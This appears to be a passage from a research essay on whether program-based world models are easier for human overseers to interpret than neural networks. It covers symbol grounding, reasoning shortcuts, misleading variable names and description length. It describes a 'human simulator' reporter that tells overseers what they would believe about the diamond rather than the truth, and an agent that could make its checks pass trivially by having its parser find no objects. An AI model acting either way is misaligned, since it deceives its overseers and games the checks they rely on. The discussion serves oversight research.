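def f(a, b, c, d):
    if d == 0:
        a = max(a - 1, 0)
    elif d == 1 and (a != 3 or c):
        a = min(a + 1, 5)
    elif d == 2 and a == 1:
        b = True
    elif d == 3 and a == 3 and b:
        c = True
    return a, b, c
```

A careful reader can still see that `a` moves between 0 and 5, that it cannot rise from 3 to 4 until `c` is true, and that `c` can only become true after `b`. But the code alone doesn't show whether `b` is a key or an exam. The program could just as well describe a career with six grades, in which an employee can take an exam in grade 1 and, after passing it, apply in grade 3 for the licence needed for further promotion.

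So Wentworth is right that the code doesn't determine what its terms refer to, but the last step of his argument seems too strong for small programs. A ten-line program without meaningful names still shows how its variables depend on one another, which nobody could work out by reading the 680 weights of the corridor's neural network. These dependencies also limit what the variables could stand for.

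### Replies to Wentworth

One commenter similarly argued that researchers would consider it great progress to discover that a neural network was performing inference on a large Bayes net, even if they could not say what the nodes meant. Someone who builds the Bayes net directly knows from the start that the system works this way. A reply partly accepted this, but pointed out that a Bayes net without its inference algorithm is a circuit of connected parts, much like a neural network.

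A commenter who works on probabilistic programming objected that people already understand some very large models, and gave as examples the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates the spread of epidemics. No single person understands the whole of any of these systems, so a model can be useful to a team even if it is too large for one person to survey. But people wrote these systems piece by piece, choosing the terms as they went, and learned how the systems worked by writing them. If a search produced the same code, nobody would have gained that understanding. The commenter also acknowledged that program synthesis was still at an early stage.

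Several people in the thread thought that probabilistic programs and neural networks differ in interpretability by degree. If a probabilistic program needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is clearly easier to interpret, but nobody can interpret either if they need a trillion and a quadrillion. The commenter who gave these figures expected any system with general intelligence to have billions of unlabelled parts, whatever it was built from.

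Another suggestion was that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Others thought this exaggerated, since even the handwriting model of Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum is useful, and claimed only that interpretable models are too simple for general intelligence. That may well be true, but it would not rule out every safety use, because an overseer may only need to read the relevant part of a world model, though that part is hard to delimit.

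### Names that mislead

A bad variable name can be worse than none, so code world models may not escape Wentworth's objection, even though the language models that write them give every variable an English name. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, describes an experiment he ran with a colleague, Avidan. Participants read six functions from real software libraries, either with their original variable names or with the letters a, b, c and so on. For three of the functions, the original names made no significant difference to how quickly people understood the code. Several participants made mistakes, all on functions with their original names, though the programmers who chose those names presumably didn't mean to mislead anyone.

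Language models are also sensitive to names. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) renamed the variables and functions in programs without changing what the programs did. The models generally did worse as the names became less informative, and misleading names often shifted their answers towards what the names suggested. A typical misleading name, from *When Names Disappear* (2025), is `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it rewrote deliberately obscured code.

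A wrong name in the first draft of a world model could survive every later repair, because a replay test checks only the program's predictions. If the overseer then asked a second language model to explain the program, the explanation might repeat the mistake.

Software engineers face a practical version of Wentworth's test when they decompile a program, turning its machine instructions back into source code. The original names are usually lost. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021) describes models that predict names based on those programmers used in similar code. The predicted names can make the code easier to follow, but they are likely to be least reliable when a program does something unusual, which is when an overseer most needs them.

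A safer approach is to test each name by experiment. If `door_open` refers to the door's actual state, it should become true when someone forces the door without a key and stay false when someone holds a picture of an open door in front of the camera. This tests the program together with the component that turns pixels into symbols, which can make its own mistakes.

### How much there is to read

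Researchers often use short programs to illustrate readability. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) includes a ten-line learned policy for a strategy game. World models can be much longer. The one PoE-World generated for *Montezuma's Revenge* has 4,000 lines, which would take 11 hours to read once at ten seconds a line. The reader would also have to consider how the small programs that make up the model interact, and 300 programs form 44,850 pairs.

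Experiments on how people understand code rarely use anything that long. Feitelson notes that researchers in the 1980s could study a complete system of 250 lines, which today would be more like one component. He argues that understanding a full system is quite different from understanding a small piece of code and builds up over days or months. Results from experiments on single functions may therefore be a poor guide to how people understand large world models.

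### What tests with people have found

Researchers often call formal models readable without testing whether people can read them. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that described formulas in temporal logic as interpretable and found that none had tested this on people other than the authors. Bashir and colleagues made the same criticism of work on programs that choose an agent's actions. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) still presents its programs as more interpretable than neural networks but leaves studies with people to future work.

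Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 62 participants. Each one saw a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a formula that restricted what the blue team could do and when. A formula might require, for example, that a player stay out of some area for the first ten steps and reach the flag later. The participants had to decide whether the formula was "valid", meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win. They were right 45 per cent of the time. Half of the formulas were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent.

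Translating the formulas into English or presenting them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Participants also approved formulas too readily. They usually judged valid formulas correctly, but they usually failed to reject formulas that allowed the blue team to lose, which is a more dangerous mistake for an overseer than rejecting a valid one.

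The task was harder than predicting one step of a world model, because the participants had to consider every plan that a formula allowed. But the vault's owners would face a similar task to find out whether a plan could pass their checks and still lose the diamond. Familiar words may not help them much either. Siu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which computer scientists trained in a formal language fell back on everyday reasoning when the formulas referred to real things.

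Because studies with people are expensive, Bashir and colleagues propose a substitute. One language model explains a program in plain English, another rebuilds the program from that explanation, and the score is higher the more similarly the two programs behave. Scores fell, as they should, when the researchers padded the programs with useless code. But the score measures what a language model can understand, and Bashir and colleagues still regard studies with people as the gold standard.

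No study appears to have tested directly whether people predict or correct a learned world model better when it is code than when it is a neural network. The closest is *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019), in which 120 people watched an agent play the strategy game StarCraft II. Those given explanations based on a causal model predicted the agent's actions better than those given other kinds of explanation. However, the model's causal diagram was drawn by hand, and participants read short explanations instead of the model itself.

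In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write programs that predict people's next actions about as well as other people can, but the participants did not read the programs. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), participants inspected a learned program, shown as a flow diagram, and suggested corrections. They rated the program before and after their feedback, which can show whether the corrections helped but not whether a neural network would have been harder to correct.

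A direct test could give one group a code world model with a mistake in it, such as the corridor program that lets an agent walk left through a locked door, and another group a neural network with the same mistake and tools for querying it. Both groups would predict next states, look for the mistake and try to fix it. A third group could do the same tasks using the program with its names replaced by letters, which would show how much the names help.

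## Perception, where raw data become symbols

Suppose the owners of the vault add this rule to their program:

```python
if not diamond_on_pedestal:
    raise_alarm()
```

Anyone can read the rule and predict what it does for either value of `diamond_on_pedestal`. The perception front-end, the component that turns raw data into the symbols a program works on, computes that value from camera images. If the front-end outputs "true" for anything bright and diamond-shaped, a thief can swap the diamond for a glass copy and the alarm will stay silent, even though the rule is correct.

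Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, connect this difficulty to the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. A symbol's grounding is its relation to what it stands for in the world, and the problem is how to connect perceptual data with abstract concepts. They add that people tend to assume a symbol means what its name suggests, because the programmer of an ordinary logic program makes sure that it does. When a trained front-end assigns the symbols, nothing guarantees that they mean what their names suggest.

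### Where the symbols come from

WorldCoder and PoE-World received their symbols as lists of objects. PoE-World's lists came from OCAtari, software that identifies the objects on an Atari screen. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found OCAtari so unreliable that they had to modify it by hand for each game, which made it infeasible to test the full set of Atari games. PoE-World needed less than a minute of demonstration, but it also needed this manual work, which measures of sample efficiency don't include.

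Xiong and colleagues describe VisualPatchWorld, which plans simple control tasks with a fitted program. It can take its symbols from the simulator's own state, from hand-built image processing, or from a vision-language model, a network that takes images as well as text. The 397-billion-parameter vision-language model recognised the objects but didn't give reliable coordinates, which a planner needs to push a block to a particular spot. Hand-built processing is therefore the default for images. The program's rules of motion still come from recorded states, and images only supply the current state when the planner makes a new plan.

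A vision-language model can also choose the symbols. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, used one to build world models for a robot from fewer than 15 demonstrations by people. A predicate is a property or relation that is either true or false of particular objects, such as `NoObjectsOnTop(table)`. Their system, pix2pred, works in four steps:

1. The vision-language model looks at the images from a demonstration and proposes facts that might matter.
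2. The software discards facts about objects that don't exist and generalises the others, so that a fact about one table becomes a predicate for any table.
3. The vision-language model judges every predicate in every image as true, false or unknown. The system treats "unknown" as false.
4. A search selects a small set of predicates, and learns the preconditions and effects of each action, so that a planner can find plans efficiently.

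In one task, the robot learned from six demonstrations of skills such as wiping a table and emptying a bin. It then solved a longer problem in a different setting, where it had to get an eraser out of a bin, clear an obstacle, wipe the table and put the eraser back. People still supplied the robot's basic skills, a short description of each object, and the predicates that define the goals.

The names in pix2pred affect what it computes, unlike the labels in Wentworth's argument. The system puts the predicate's name into the vision-language model's prompt, so replacing `NoObjectsOnTop` with a random string would probably change the answers. This ties the symbol to how people use those words, as far as the model has learned that usage. But the search keeps predicates because they help with planning, and one that the model consistently misjudges could still help. Because "unknown" counts as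 false, blocking the vault's camera would make `DiamondOnPedestal` false and raise the alarm, but it would also make `ThiefInRoom` false, even if a thief were there.

### A parser that the agent writes

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without a list of objects, so the agent in *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write a Python parser that finds them. The parser takes the grid of coloured cells and lists each object with its type, position and other properties. The model also writes the transition function, the reward function and a planner, and it can revise any of these after a wrong prediction.

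An agent that can revise its own parser could make every prediction about objects trivially correct by having the parser find no objects. To prevent this, when the agent learns from the screen, the replay test compares the predicted and actual colour of each cell. The agent may exclude a timer display, but only if it is a straight strip at most two cells wide.

OPINE-World also keeps a table of beliefs about what actions do. Each row stands for a type of object, an action and a context, which at first lists the types of neighbouring objects but not which side they are on. The row counts how often each effect occurred, such as a change of position, a disappearance or no change. From these counts, the system estimates the probability of effect e as

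q(e) = (1 + C(e)) / (m + n)

where C(e) is the number of times e occurred in that row, n is the row's total, and m is the number of different effects seen anywhere in the table. The row's uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ q(e) log q(e), divided by log m. It is 1 if all effects are equally likely and approaches 0 as one effect becomes certain.

Suppose the player is next to a wall and tries to move right ten times. It moves six times and stays where it is four times. These games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and a mixed row means that the description of the state leaves something out. Here it leaves out whether the wall is on the player's right. If these are the only two effects seen so far, adding that property has the following result:

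| Row | Moved | Stayed | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player moves right | 6 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Player moves right, nothing in the way | 6 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Player moves right, wall in the way | 0 | 4 | 0.65 |

The average uncertainty, weighted by the number of tries, falls from 0.98 to 0.59, and it would fall further with more tries. The system adds a property to the context only if doing so lowers the uncertainty by at least 0.05 and produces a group of three or more tries in which one effect occurs at least 95 per cent of the time. It looks first at the rows where the uncertainty multiplied by the number of tries is highest. The first row in the table scores 9.8. A row with two tries and two different outcomes would score 2 and have lower priority, since it may just need more data.

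The table cannot identify the cause of a mixed row. The agent may have grouped movable blocks and fixed walls under one type, the parser may have confused two objects, or the outcome may depend on something hidden. The system logs the overall uncertainty as "ontology error", but Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that all three causes affect it. The agent has to propose an explanation and test it. It keeps plain-English notes of untested explanations, and of rejected ones with the evidence against them. In one game, the agent finished the first three levels in an average of 217 actions with these notes and 438 without them. An overseer could also use the notes to learn why the agent adopted a particular distinction.

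### How much the belief table helped

OPINE-World scored 78.40 per cent on the 25 public games, compared with 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 alone. The whole increase can't be attributed to the table of beliefs and the parser, because the agent that Lehmann and colleagues built around the same language model scored slightly higher without any program. Removing the table gives a better measure of its value. When Courtis and colleagues did this, the score fell by 20.24 points, to 58.16 per cent, and the agent finished 126 levels instead of 160.

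The agent without the table tended to keep rearranging familiar objects. In one game, it was still trying new arrangements of the same coloured pieces after more than 900 steps, and it never properly worked out what a button did. After 400 actions per game, the full system scored 65.97 and the agent without the table scored 52.96. Making that agent sometimes head for a random object lowered its score to 39.49. However, the table sometimes directed the full system towards uncertainties irrelevant to winning.

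Committing too early to a set of categories also caused problems. In a test on one game, Courtis and colleagues required the program to keep separate rules for each type of object. Its accuracy on unseen transitions averaged 64 per cent over five runs, compared with 84 per cent for the usual, more flexible structure. The results varied widely between runs, partly because some programs had the wrong types from early on and were hard to repair.

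The method depends on the games being deterministic and discrete. If a lock jams on two of every ten tries, its row will always have mixed results, and the system would look for a property that doesn't exist. The games also have 16 exact colours and no shadows, blur or reflections, so a short Python parser can separate the objects. Nobody has shown that an agent can write a comparable parser for ordinary camera images.

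### Right decisions from wrong concepts

Some mistakes in a front-end never cause a wrong prediction in training, so neither a replay test nor a belief table can catch them. Marconato and colleagues call them reasoning shortcuts. They occur in neuro-symbolic systems, where a neural network turns the input into concepts and rules turn the concepts into an answer. If the training data give the correct answers but not the correct concepts, the network can learn any concepts that lead to those answers.

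Take a car with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, otherwise go". People label each training image with "stop" or "go" but don't mark what is in it. Now suppose the network swaps the two concepts:

| On the road | Correct concepts | Swapped concepts | Decision with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none | go |
| Red light | `red_light` | `pedestrian` | stop |
| Pedestrian | `pedestrian` | `red_light` | stop |
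| Both | both | both | stop |

The decisions are the same in every row, so more training images of this kind would not help. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) notes that the shortcut remains possible even with an exhaustive training set. The swap is one of many possible errors. An empty road must produce no concepts, but each of the other three situations can produce any of the three combinations that lead to "stop". There are therefore 3³ = 27 ways to assign the concepts, and only one is correct.

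The error becomes dangerous when the rules change. Suppose engineers add an exception that lets emergency vehicles pass a red light if there are no pedestrians. An ambulance approaches a pedestrian at a green light. The network outputs `red_light` instead of `pedestrian`, so the ambulance drives on. Even before the change, the program would have attributed the car's stops for pedestrians to red lights that weren't there. An engineer could also have proved that the program always stops when `pedestrian` is true, but the proof would not have covered real pedestrians, which the network labels `red_light`.

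*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In the driving example, the rule treats the two concepts identically. Arithmetic rules can also be symmetric. Suppose a network learns to recognise the digits 0 to 3 from examples that give only the sum of two digits modulo 4. If it reads 0 as 2, 1 as 3, 2 as 0 and 3 as 1, it shifts each digit by 2 modulo 4. The two shifts add up to 4, so every answer is still correct. Ordinary sums rule out this misreading if the data include pairs of equal digits, because two equal digits that sum to 6 must both be 3. The rules and the data can therefore matter as much as the network in determining whether a front-end learns the right concepts.

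Opaque networks can have this problem too. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) points out that an ordinary image network could learn a single detector for both red lights and pedestrians. But a variable called `pedestrian` is more likely than an unnamed detector to give readers false confidence.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in the training images, but this takes a lot of work. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) instead uses prototypes, typical examples of each concept that the network can compare with new images. This could require far fewer labels, since people would not have to label every image.

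Another remedy is to train on several tasks that use the same concepts. If the car also trains on emergencies, where it must stop for pedestrians but may pass red lights, swapping the concepts leads to wrong decisions. Only four of the 27 possible assignments give correct decisions on both tasks. All four detect pedestrians correctly, but three make mistakes about the traffic light when a pedestrian is present. This remedy requires no concept labels, but someone has to find a second task where swapping the concepts causes errors and collect data for it.

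Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, changed how the rules connect to the network and found that this plays a critical role in reducing shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues argue that a new architecture alone cannot prevent them. The two claims are compatible, since a design can make less likely a shortcut that the rules still permit. According to Marconato and colleagues, nobody has yet found an effective remedy that generally avoids substantial labelling costs.

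The most encouraging result for world models comes from Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*. They gave their system the complete rules of small grid games, but only a few labels for each recording, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal. The network learned to recognise the agent, walls, lava and other objects almost perfectly, in most cases even from 50 recordings. They then replaced the rule for a door so that it opened and closed at every step. Without retraining its network, the system solved 94.9 per cent of the new problems, compared with 7.2 per cent for a purely neural world model. (The neural model had no way to receive the new rule, so this shows the benefit of editable rules more than a difference in learning ability.)

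Even with complete rules, success depended on the details of training. One rule implied that if the agent tries to move right and doesn't move, there must be a wall on its right. The network could satisfy this rule by never detecting an agent, so Andreoni and colleagues had to block that solution. When they used a different mathematical version of "and" and "or", the network failed to learn the concepts with any amount of data they tried. They also warn that incomplete rules could bring shortcuts back. An agent that has to discover the rules, as OPINE-World does, starts with far fewer constraints on its concepts.

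### State in code, pictures from a network

A system can also start with symbols and have a neural network draw the pictures. In *Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026), a coding agent writes and revises a program that holds the state of a simulated world. The program determines, for example, whether an attack is close enough to hit its target. Other software turns the state into a proxy video, a crude animation of where everything is and how the camera moves. A video model then turns the proxy into realistic footage.

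As in the corridor program, a door stays unlocked while out of view because a variable records that it is unlocked. The video model determines only how the door looks. The footage might not match the state, however, and Chen and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that it does. They judged by eye that the video model followed proxies from simple worlds.

The system has no grounding problem when its world is invented, because a door is open whenever the program sets it to open. But the diamond in the vault already exists, so its owners have to find out where it is. Chen and colleagues also needed perception to make proxies from recordings of the real world, because this required 3D reconstructions and labelled objects.

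### What remains of the ontology problem

A readable program would make the vault's translation problem smaller. The reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined had to extract the truth about the diamond from everything a predictor computes. A front-end only has to answer a fixed list of questions about the present, in terms that people chose, and the owners can test it by moving the diamond themselves. Front-ends can answer such questions almost perfectly on clean game screens.

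For camera images, though, much of the problem has moved into the front-end, which is usually a neural network. The 397-billion-parameter network in VisualPatchWorld is far larger than the program it supplies with symbols, and no easier to read than an opaque predictor. The owners can test it on cases they know about, but in those cases they could already judge a reporter's answers.

Labelled examples can separate red lights from pedestrians because they look different, but no number of labels can separate a diamond from a copy that produces the same image. OPINE-World's table would also miss the difference, because it detects a missing property only when cases that look the same lead to results that look different. If the copy always looks like the diamond, no row will contain mixed results. The program could still track the theft with a rule that makes `diamond_on_pedestal` false whenever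 a plan swaps the diamond, whatever the camera shows, but someone would have to think of that swap before writing the rule.

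## Whether the simplest program uses human concepts

If people choose a program's terms, as the vault's owners did with `diamond_on_pedestal`, the program starts out with human concepts. A search that invents its own terms may not arrive at human concepts, but most searches favour short programs. DreamCoder adds functions that shorten its solutions, symbolic regression penalises long formulas, and Rodionov prompted some of his agents to merge special cases into general rules. If the shortest accurate program usually described the world as people do, this preference would strongly support the third premise, that a program's terms mean what a reader takes them to mean.

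### Counting bits

The description length of some data is the number of bits needed to write down a model, plus the number needed to write down the data given the model. If the model gives the data a probability of p, the second number is −log₂ p.

The jamming lock opened on eight of ten tries. With `flip(0.5)`, each try takes one bit to record, for a total of ten. With `flip(0.8)`, each success takes 0.32 bits and each failure 2.32, for a total of 7.2. That saves 2.8 bits, so `flip(0.8)` gives the shorter description overall only if it takes less than 2.8 bits more to write down than `flip(0.5)`.

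In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short programs into a prior that covers everything a computer could predict:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with the data x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. To predict what comes next, we discard the programs that contradict the data and average the predictions of the rest, weighting each program by 2^(−ℓ(p)). A program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight. No computer can calculate this sum exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce the right output. Practical systems use cruder measures, such as the number of symbols in a formula.

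A program's length also depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program in language A that outputs x. For any two universal languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for all data x,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

The proof is to write an interpreter for B in language A and put it in front of the B program. The constant is the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on the data but can be large. Even a compact Python interpreter takes up a few hundred kilobytes, or a few million bits.

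With few data, a much smaller constant can decide which hypothesis is shorter. Suppose `flip(0.5)` takes 8 bits in language A and 14 in language B, while `flip(0.8)` takes 14 bits in A and 8 in B. The table gives the total description lengths for the lock if it opens on 80 per cent of tries:

| | 10 tries, A | 10 tries, B | 100 tries, A | 100 tries, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `flip(0.5)` | 18.0 | 24.0 | 108.0 | 114.0 |
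| `flip(0.8)` | 21.2 | 15.2 | 86.2 | 80.2 |

The two languages favour different models after ten tries, but both favour `flip(0.8)` after 100. Each try adds about 0.28 bits of evidence, so it takes 22 tries to overcome the six-bit handicap in language A.

### Green and grue

More data help only if the hypotheses predict different data. In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman published an example of two hypotheses that predict the same data until a chosen date. Call an object "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. (Goodman left the date open.) Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they make different predictions about emeralds that nobody examines before 2030.

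Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language used to define them. In English, "green" is simpler because the definition of "grue" includes a date. But in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the two colours, "green" would have to be defined as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. If the longer definition adds 30 bits, Solomonoff's prior favours green emeralds over grue ones by a billion to one in English, and the odds are reversed in the other language. Emeralds examined before 2030 cannot change either ratio.

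*BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek et al., 2026) reports a similar case in a neural network. Its benchmark shows a learner a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and tests whether the learner can make the same change to a new grid. In one task, the rule was to change the first object in reading order, which in both examples was also the rightmost object. A network called NEO reproduced both examples, but then wrongly changed the rightmost object in the new grid.

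The benchmark's software adds examples until all the selection rules that fit them give the same answer. But that version of the benchmark did not include "rightmost" as a rule, so the software evidently did not check whether it also fit the examples. The examples were unambiguous only within the designers' vocabulary. On simple tasks of this kind, NEO made the right change to the wrong object about 25 per cent of the time.

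### A complete program with no diamond in it

The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A cell is live at the next step if it has three live neighbours, or if it has two and is already live. This program predicts every future state of the grid:

```python
from collections import Counter

def step(live):
    near = Counter((x + i, y + j) for x, y in live
                   for i in (-1, 0, 1) for j in (-1, 0, 1) if i or j)
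    return {c for c in near if near[c] == 3 or near[c] == 2 and c in live}
```

People who watch the game soon notice gliders, groups of five live cells that move one cell diagonally every four steps. The program has no definition of a glider. A programmer could add one by listing the 16 arrangements that a glider can take, but this would lengthen the program without improving its predictions, so a search for the shortest program would leave it out. Similarly, a short program for the physical world might describe particles and fields but have no term for a diamond.

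This causes trouble for an AI system whose goal refers to diamonds. In 2011, Peter de Blanc used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when a system adopts a better model of the world that lacks the things its goal refers to. He proposed looking for a map between the old and new states that preserves, as closely as possible, how actions lead from one state to another. Suppose an agent wants to reach cell 5 of our corridor and then learns that the corridor consists of 12 half-size cells. The map matches each old cell to a pair of new ones, so the goal becomes reaching cell 10 or 11.

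Structure alone may not be enough to find the right map. The corridor program also fits a career with six grades, so a map that preserves its structure could match the corridor's key with an exam. Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding the right correspondence ontology identification. In 2021, they could not tell whether it made up 50 or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty of getting a predictor to report the information it contains.

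### Which reporter is shorter

The vault's owners trained their reporter on easy cases, in which the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers. A preference for short reporters might still select the direct translator, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The human simulator has to include the entire human model of the world, a method of inference, and a way to read the predicted video.

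Whether the direct translator is shorter than the human simulator depends on what the predictor's model consists of. As an invented example, suppose the human model has 1,000 concepts, and each takes 1,000 bits to write down along with its relations to the others. Inference and reading the video take another 50,000 bits, so the human simulator takes 1.05 million. If the predictor's model consists of solid objects, defining each human concept in terms of them might take 300 bits, so the direct translator needs only 300,000. If the model consists of atoms, each definition might take 5,000 bits, so the direct translator needs 5 million. The human simulator's length is the same in both cases, because the video is the only part of the predictor it uses.

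The owners could train a separate reporter for one question, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal. The direct translator would then need only a few definitions, while the human simulator would still need most of the human model. Christiano and colleagues reply that even one definition has no obvious maximum length, since the predictor's model can keep growing while the human model stays the same. Their example is a predictor with more and more layers between its basic terms and the number of people in a room, though they admit this is not very realistic.

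Nobody knows the real numbers, so the argument shows only that a preference for short reporters might favour the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about a preference for fast reporters, because the human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the video, whereas the direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. But if the training questions are easy for a person and the direct translator has to search the predictor's 10¹³ variables, the human simulator could still be faster.

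They also consider rewarding reporters that use only the early steps of the predictor's computation, before it has worked out the video. Suppose a robber rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the predictor has worked out that the camera is rigged, its computation has settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either point is settled would finish sooner than an honest one.

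### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, who argued that diagrams are no easier to interpret than neural networks, has also given a reason to expect other learners to share human concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims. The first is that most details of a physical system have no effect far away, so a short summary is enough to predict its distant effects. The second is that many kinds of learner will find roughly the same summaries. The third is that people's everyday concepts are mostly such summaries.

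The air in a room has about 10²⁷ molecules, but someone who wants to know whether a window will break needs little more than the pressure on each side. The number of molecules also weakens the argument from the Game of Life. The laws of physics may be short, but a prediction also needs a starting state. An hour of compressed video takes roughly 10¹⁰ bits, so a learner with only the video needs a coarser description, because a model that listed every molecule would be far longer than the data.

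Which summary is enough depends on what the learner has to predict. A perfect copy of the diamond has the same weight, hardness and appearance as the original. Which one is the original matters to the owners, but it has hardly any effect on the rest of the world except through people who care about it, so a good summary for predicting video could leave it out. The claim that different learners converge has a similar weakness. The Othello networks seemed to group positions by their legal moves, which was enough for the task they had trained on. Defenders of the claim can reply that a learner with a wider range of tasks would need to represent where the pieces are.

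Limited computing time gives another reason to expect high-level concepts. If nothing is in a glider's way, a program with a concept of gliders can skip 4,000 steps by moving the glider 1,000 cells diagonally. How much this speed matters depends on how we take running time into account. Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so halving the time offsets one extra bit of length. Making a program a million times faster then offsets only about 20 bits, which is probably less than a definition of gliders would add. A strict time limit has a much stronger effect, because it rules out the cell-by-cell program altogether.

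Learners in the real world face strict limits, so they will need shortcuts, but people's shortcuts are suited to people's limits. People need the concept of a crowd because they can keep only a few things in mind at once, and a system that can track 10,000 individuals may not need it. Christiano and colleagues imagined a system that forecasts societies without referring to anyone's beliefs. It would also use high-level concepts, though not ours.

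Code written by people is probably the most dependable source of human concepts. We can treat a language model as a programming language in which a program with a probability of 2⁻ⁿ is n bits long. Doors that need keys take few bits to describe in this language because people have written so many of them, while grue takes many. Goodman's own solution was similar, since he held that we should prefer "green" because people have long used it in successful predictions.

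This advantage depends on the domain. Where human concepts are not enough to model the domain, a search that starts from human code has to build new terms, and their names may not describe them accurately.

### Four variables nobody could name

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, tested what a machine would find if nobody told it which quantities to measure. They used videos of nine systems, ranging from a pendulum to a flame, and their method has three steps:

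1. A neural network learns to predict the next two frames from the current two. Each frame has 49,152 numbers, and the network has to pass the information through a much narrower layer.
2. An algorithm estimates how many independent quantities that layer represents. If points are spread over a surface, the number within a small distance r of any one point grows as r², and if they fill a solid, it grows as r³. The rate of growth therefore reveals the number of dimensions.
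3. Another network compresses the layer into exactly that many variables.

A double pendulum, which has one arm hanging from another, needs four variables to describe its state, usually the angle and angular velocity of each arm. According to TweakTown, Chen and colleagues' method estimated 4.7. They rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, so the method relied on a little physics.

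The number of variables was right, but most of them were unfamiliar. IFLScience reported that two seemed to resemble the angles of the arms and that the others remained unexplained. Columbia Engineering (2022) announced the result as the discovery of "alternative physics".

The variables contained much the same information as the usual ones, so that description is too strong. Chen and colleagues used labelled examples to train a small network to convert the variables into angles, with an error of about 10 degrees, and into angular velocities, with errors of 88 and 127 degrees per second. People could therefore partly translate variables they could not name. But the translation required trusted measurements of the angles, and the vault's owners have no equivalent for the cases that worry them.

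The experiment also shows why compactness is not enough to pick out human terms. If a and b describe a system completely, so do a + b and a − b, which are also just two variables. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, found that the earlier variables often jumped abruptly as the system moved, which made them unsuitable for calculus. They added a constraint that the variables must change smoothly, and another that stopped them from collapsing into a narrow range. The new variables still had no names, but scientists could use them to find a pendulum's resting point and estimate its natural frequency. This improvement came from the added constraints, since the number of variables had not changed.

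### Symbols that stand for moves

NEO, the Neural Theorizer, comes from KAIST, a university in South Korea. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, designed it to explain a change between two observations as a sequence of symbols. The symbols have no meaning at first. A network learns what each one does to the state, and another learns which to apply next. NEO then chooses the number of steps k that minimises

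λᵏ × error after k steps

When λ is 1.2, a three-step explanation beats a one-step explanation only if its error is at least 31 per cent smaller. When λ is 1, longer explanations are not penalised.

In one test, an object moved up to three cells on a grid, and NEO received only the object's start and end positions. "Up" was the only single step in the training data, so NEO had to infer the other three directions from longer moves. With room for 36 symbols and λ at 1, it found all four directions, although a few symbols stood for combinations such as right and down. It also explained 97.6 per cent of unfamiliar combinations well enough to repeat them from a new starting point. Raising λ to 1.2 strengthened the preference for short explanations, but many symbols then stood for compound moves instead of the single steps a person would use, and the success rate fell to 16.0 per cent.

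This penalty counts only the steps in each explanation and ignores the size of the vocabulary. A full description length would also include every symbol's definition, but compound symbols can still make the total shorter if there are enough examples. There are 24 possible moves of up to three cells, and if all are equally common, naming one directly takes 4.6 bits. Spelling it out takes about 6.1 bits on average, at two bits per step plus a little to mark the length. If each definition takes 20 bits, the 20 extra definitions add 400 bits, and the shorter explanations save that much in fewer than 300 examples.

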